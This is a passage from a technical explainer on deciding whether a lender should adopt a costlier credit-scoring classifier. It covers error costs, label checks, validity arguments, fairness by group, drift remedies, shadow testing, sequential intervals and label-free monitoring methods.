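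The best window of validation data for choosing a model varies widely. Han and colleagues used their method to choose among models of Dubai apartment prices, which changed abruptly. Choosing with the latest four months of validation data gave an average squared error of 0.069, choosing with up to 256 months gave 0.095, and their method gave 0.071. They also estimated the share of machine-learning papers that were about deep learning. That share changed slowly, and a 64-week window worked much better than a single week.

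In the lender's example, A's lead is −0.2 points in the latest quarter, −0.05 over the latest four quarters and 0.22 over all six. All three figures are well below the 0.6 points that would justify A's extra cost.

### Other costs and other labels

The lender should next recalculate the comparison over the range of costs it wrote down. Cost curves do this for all costs and class proportions, but the cases where the classifiers disagree can be enough to show how easily one classifier's lead could disappear.

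Suppose that in the first test B correctly identified g more defaulters than A among the 600 disagreements. A must then have correctly accepted 80 + g more good customers than B. If missing a defaulter costs r times as much as refusing a good customer, A saves

80 + g − rg

units, where one unit is the cost of refusing a good customer. With g = 20, A is cheaper only if r is below five. At a cost ratio of ten, B needs to catch only nine more defaulters than A to be cheaper, even though it makes 80 more errors.

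Only the labels of cases where the classifiers disagree affect A's lead in errors. If 40 of the 340 cases credited to A, or 0.4% of the test set, had the wrong label, the two classifiers would make the same number of errors. The lender can therefore recheck the 600 disagreements instead of all 10,000 records, as long as the reviewers don't know which classifier made which prediction. It should also repeat the comparison with other reasonable definitions of default, such as three and four months in arrears. If A wins under only one definition or a narrow range of costs, the lender needs a good reason to believe that definition or those costs are right.

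### What the lender can claim

Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt a four-step method from psychological and educational testing for judging claims based on test scores:

1. State the intended conclusion precisely and break it into smaller inferences.
2. List the conditions that would make each inference valid.
3. Gather evidence for and against each condition.
4. Narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports, then check it again.

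The table applies the method to the claim "A will serve this lender better than B". It takes the names of the inferences from Freiesleben and Zezulka and the evidence from the example.

| Inference | Main conditions | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization: A makes fewer errors on cases like those in the first test | Neither classifier learned from the test cases, which are a large random sample | Strong: a lead of 0.8 points with a standard error of 0.24 |
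| Extrapolation: A will also make fewer errors in later quarters | The lead holds up across periods and performance measures | Weak: the interval includes zero and the lead seems to be falling |
| Conceptualization: fewer recorded errors mean better judgments of applicants | The labels are right, and the data represent everyone who applies | Incomplete: the lender has no outcomes for most rejected applicants |
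| Decision: the lender should use A | The decision reflects the real costs, treats groups fairly and has no harmful wider effects | Against A on cost, with fairness and wider effects still untested |

A classifier can be more accurate on average and still be unfair to one group. A's lead of 80 cases could consist of 100 more correct decisions among 9,000 majority applicants and 20 fewer among 1,000 minority applicants, which would make A two percentage points less accurate than B for the minority. The lender should calculate the lead separately for each relevant group, even though the results for small groups will be less precise.

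The wider effects of using classifier A are harder to test. If A relied heavily on answers that are easy to change, applicants might learn to change them. A could also lead the lender to reject a kind of applicant it needs to learn about, as in Hand's example of drivers of white cars.

The evidence supports the narrower claim that, among the applicants the lender accepted over the six later quarters, A's error rate was on average about 0.2 percentage points lower than B's, and that this advantage came from the first two quarters. The method shows where more evidence would help most, though it doesn't strengthen the existing evidence. Another 10,000 cases from the first period would strengthen only the generalization inference, which is already the best supported.

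### Choosing a classifier or a remedy

At £500 per error, an average lead of 0.22 points is worth about £11,000 per 10,000 applicants, well below A's extra cost of £30,000. Even the upper end of the interval for the average lead, 0.70 points, is worth £35,000, only £5,000 more than that cost. The lender should choose B unless it can make A cheaper or make A's lead last longer.

The £30,000 should include upkeep: retraining, checking the inputs, explaining decisions and training new staff. The Federal Reserve guidance treats complexity as a source of risk that the rigour of testing should reflect. A complex classifier may therefore cost more to supervise every year, as well as more to build. But even a simple classifier, such as a weighted sum of 200 overlapping measurements, can be hard to explain to a declined applicant.

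In his rejoinder, Hand advises analysts who suspect a particular mismatch to address it directly or regularize more heavily to allow for it. To address it directly, they should model an expected change in the population, adjust for a selective sample, or, if they want to maximize profit, fit and judge the classifier by profit. If they suspect no particular mismatch, he still recommends the simple method.

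Modelling the drift makes sense when the change has a known cause or a regular pattern, such as a seasonal rise in missed payments, and the records cover several repetitions of it. Sometimes only a small part of the model has to change. *Validation of prediction models* found that, among patients in hospital with heart failure, the effects of the measurements on risk varied very little between hospitals or over time, but the overall level of risk varied substantially. A hospital could correct for most of this variation by adjusting the predictions up or down, without replacing the classifier.

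Extra regularization is more suitable when analysts expect change but can't predict its form. Cross-validation then chooses too little, as Friedman warned, so it's better to use the amount that would have worked best across several earlier gaps between training and use. This still assumes that future changes will resemble past ones. Image experiments by Miller and colleagues showed that more regularization doesn't always help on new cases, so the lender should test the more regularized version of A on later quarters, like any other candidate.

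Frequent retraining works best when changes are gradual and outcomes are known quickly, so it helps much less with 24-month loans. Each new version also needs testing, and its lead over B may differ from the previous version's.

Collecting better measurements is often the most effective remedy, as Hand argued. Friedman says that representative, high-quality training data usually matter more than the choice of classifier, but that the best classifier can still help considerably once such data exist. New measurements take time to evaluate, however. A lender that starts recording applicants' rent payments today must wait two years to learn how well they predict the outcome of a 24-month loan.

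The lender also has to collect the measurements in the same way during training and use. *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity* found that differences in how people measured the predictors substantially affected how well models worked in use. For example, a lender might check income against payslips during development but later rely on what applicants type into a web form.

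Keeping the simple classifier is the best choice when the elaborate one's extra accuracy is worth less than it costs and nobody can identify a change that the elaborate one could be designed to handle, as is the case for this lender.

### Running both classifiers on live cases

If the lender chooses B, it can still run A in the background and store both predictions for every applicant. This exposes problems that historical data can hide, such as a measurement that arrives too late to be used. The lender should also recalculate some of the live predictions from its stored records. If the results differ, the test data differ from the data the classifier receives in use.

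In a background test, B makes the decisions while A only records what it would have done, so the lender sees outcomes only for applicants B accepts. The lender can learn how often A would have been right to decline one of them, but not how often A would have been right to accept someone B declined. To compare the two fairly, the lender has to accept a small random share of the applicants on whom they disagree, or use the corrections for rejected applicants, which require extra assumptions.

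The lender will want to check the results as they come in, but an ordinary 95% interval is valid for only one check. If two classifiers are equally good and the lender checks after each of ten equal batches of cases, the interval will exclude zero at least once in about 19% of trials. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, developed intervals that stay valid no matter how often the lender checks or when it decides to stop. The main versions require only that the scores have known limits. Unlike the widely used Diebold–Mariano test, they don't require conditions to stay the same.

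Choe and Ramdas used these intervals to compare two sources of predictions for 25,165 baseball games played from 2010 to 2019. The betting odds were better on average than the website FiveThirtyEight's forecasts, but the evidence became clear only after about 10,000 games. A lender comparing two classifiers that disagree on 6% of cases would need about 58,000 cases to distinguish a lead of 0.2 percentage points from zero, even with a single look at the results and an unchanging population. Intervals that allow repeated looks are wider, so they would require more cases. They also describe the average lead so far, so the lender would still have to judge whether it will continue.

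### Monitoring before the outcomes arrive

A lender with 24-month loans cannot wait for complete outcomes before noticing a problem, but it can count missing and late inputs every day. In the four clinical systems that Kopanitsa studied, the number of missing inputs grew and data delays lengthened before or alongside the loss of calibration.

Once some outcomes arrive, the lender should check calibration as well as ranking, because in Kopanitsa's study calibration usually worsened first.

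Other methods try to estimate accuracy from the classifier's own outputs. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) uses labelled cases to train a second model that predicts whether the classifier is right, based on signals such as the classifier's confidence. It averages these predictions over the old test cases and over the new, unlabelled ones. A statistical test then checks whether estimated accuracy has fallen by more than a chosen margin, and the result is either "suitable" or "inconclusive".

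Pouget and colleagues ran nearly 29,000 tests on satellite images from different years and regions. In the roughly 8,400 tests where accuracy had fallen by more than three percentage points, the method never rated the classifier as suitable. It made some mistakes when the fall was smaller. The method is accurate enough to detect a serious failure, but far too coarse to show whether A is still half a percentage point more accurate than B.

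The method also depends on the second model remaining accurate on the new cases, and Pouget and colleagues recommend labelling a small sample from time to time to check this. Suppose the second model correctly estimates the classifier's accuracy at 90% on the old test cases, but estimates 89% on the new cases when the true figure is 86%. If a fall of up to two points is allowed, the classifier would wrongly appear suitable. Correcting for the three-point overestimate gives the true fall of four points.

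In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) present an alarm for continuous use. They train a second model to predict errors, but use it only to flag cases where the error is likely to be large. The alarm sounds when the share of flagged cases rises clearly above its earlier level. In their experiments, the second models explained less than 30% of the variation in the errors. Even so, they found between 40% and 90% of the cases with large errors, and usually no more than a quarter of the cases they flagged were wrongly flagged. The guarantee against false alarms holds only if wrongly flagged cases do not become more common during use.

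Neither method can detect a change that leaves the inputs the same. If a recession makes people with the same recorded incomes and debts more likely to default, the classifier receives the same inputs and produces the same scores. Changes of this kind were the most common in the tabular data sets that Liu and colleagues examined, so a lender also needs data on early outcomes, such as missed payments in the first few months.

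An organization that can buy labels, such as a hospital that pays specialists to review scans, can save money by labelling only the cases on which the two classifiers disagree. About 220 randomly chosen disagreements are enough to estimate, to within 6.6 percentage points, how often A is right when the two disagree. That margin is roughly the difference between the 56.7% in the first test and the 50% at which A's lead disappears. If the classifiers disagree on 6% of scans, the hospital would find 220 disagreements in about 3,700 scans.
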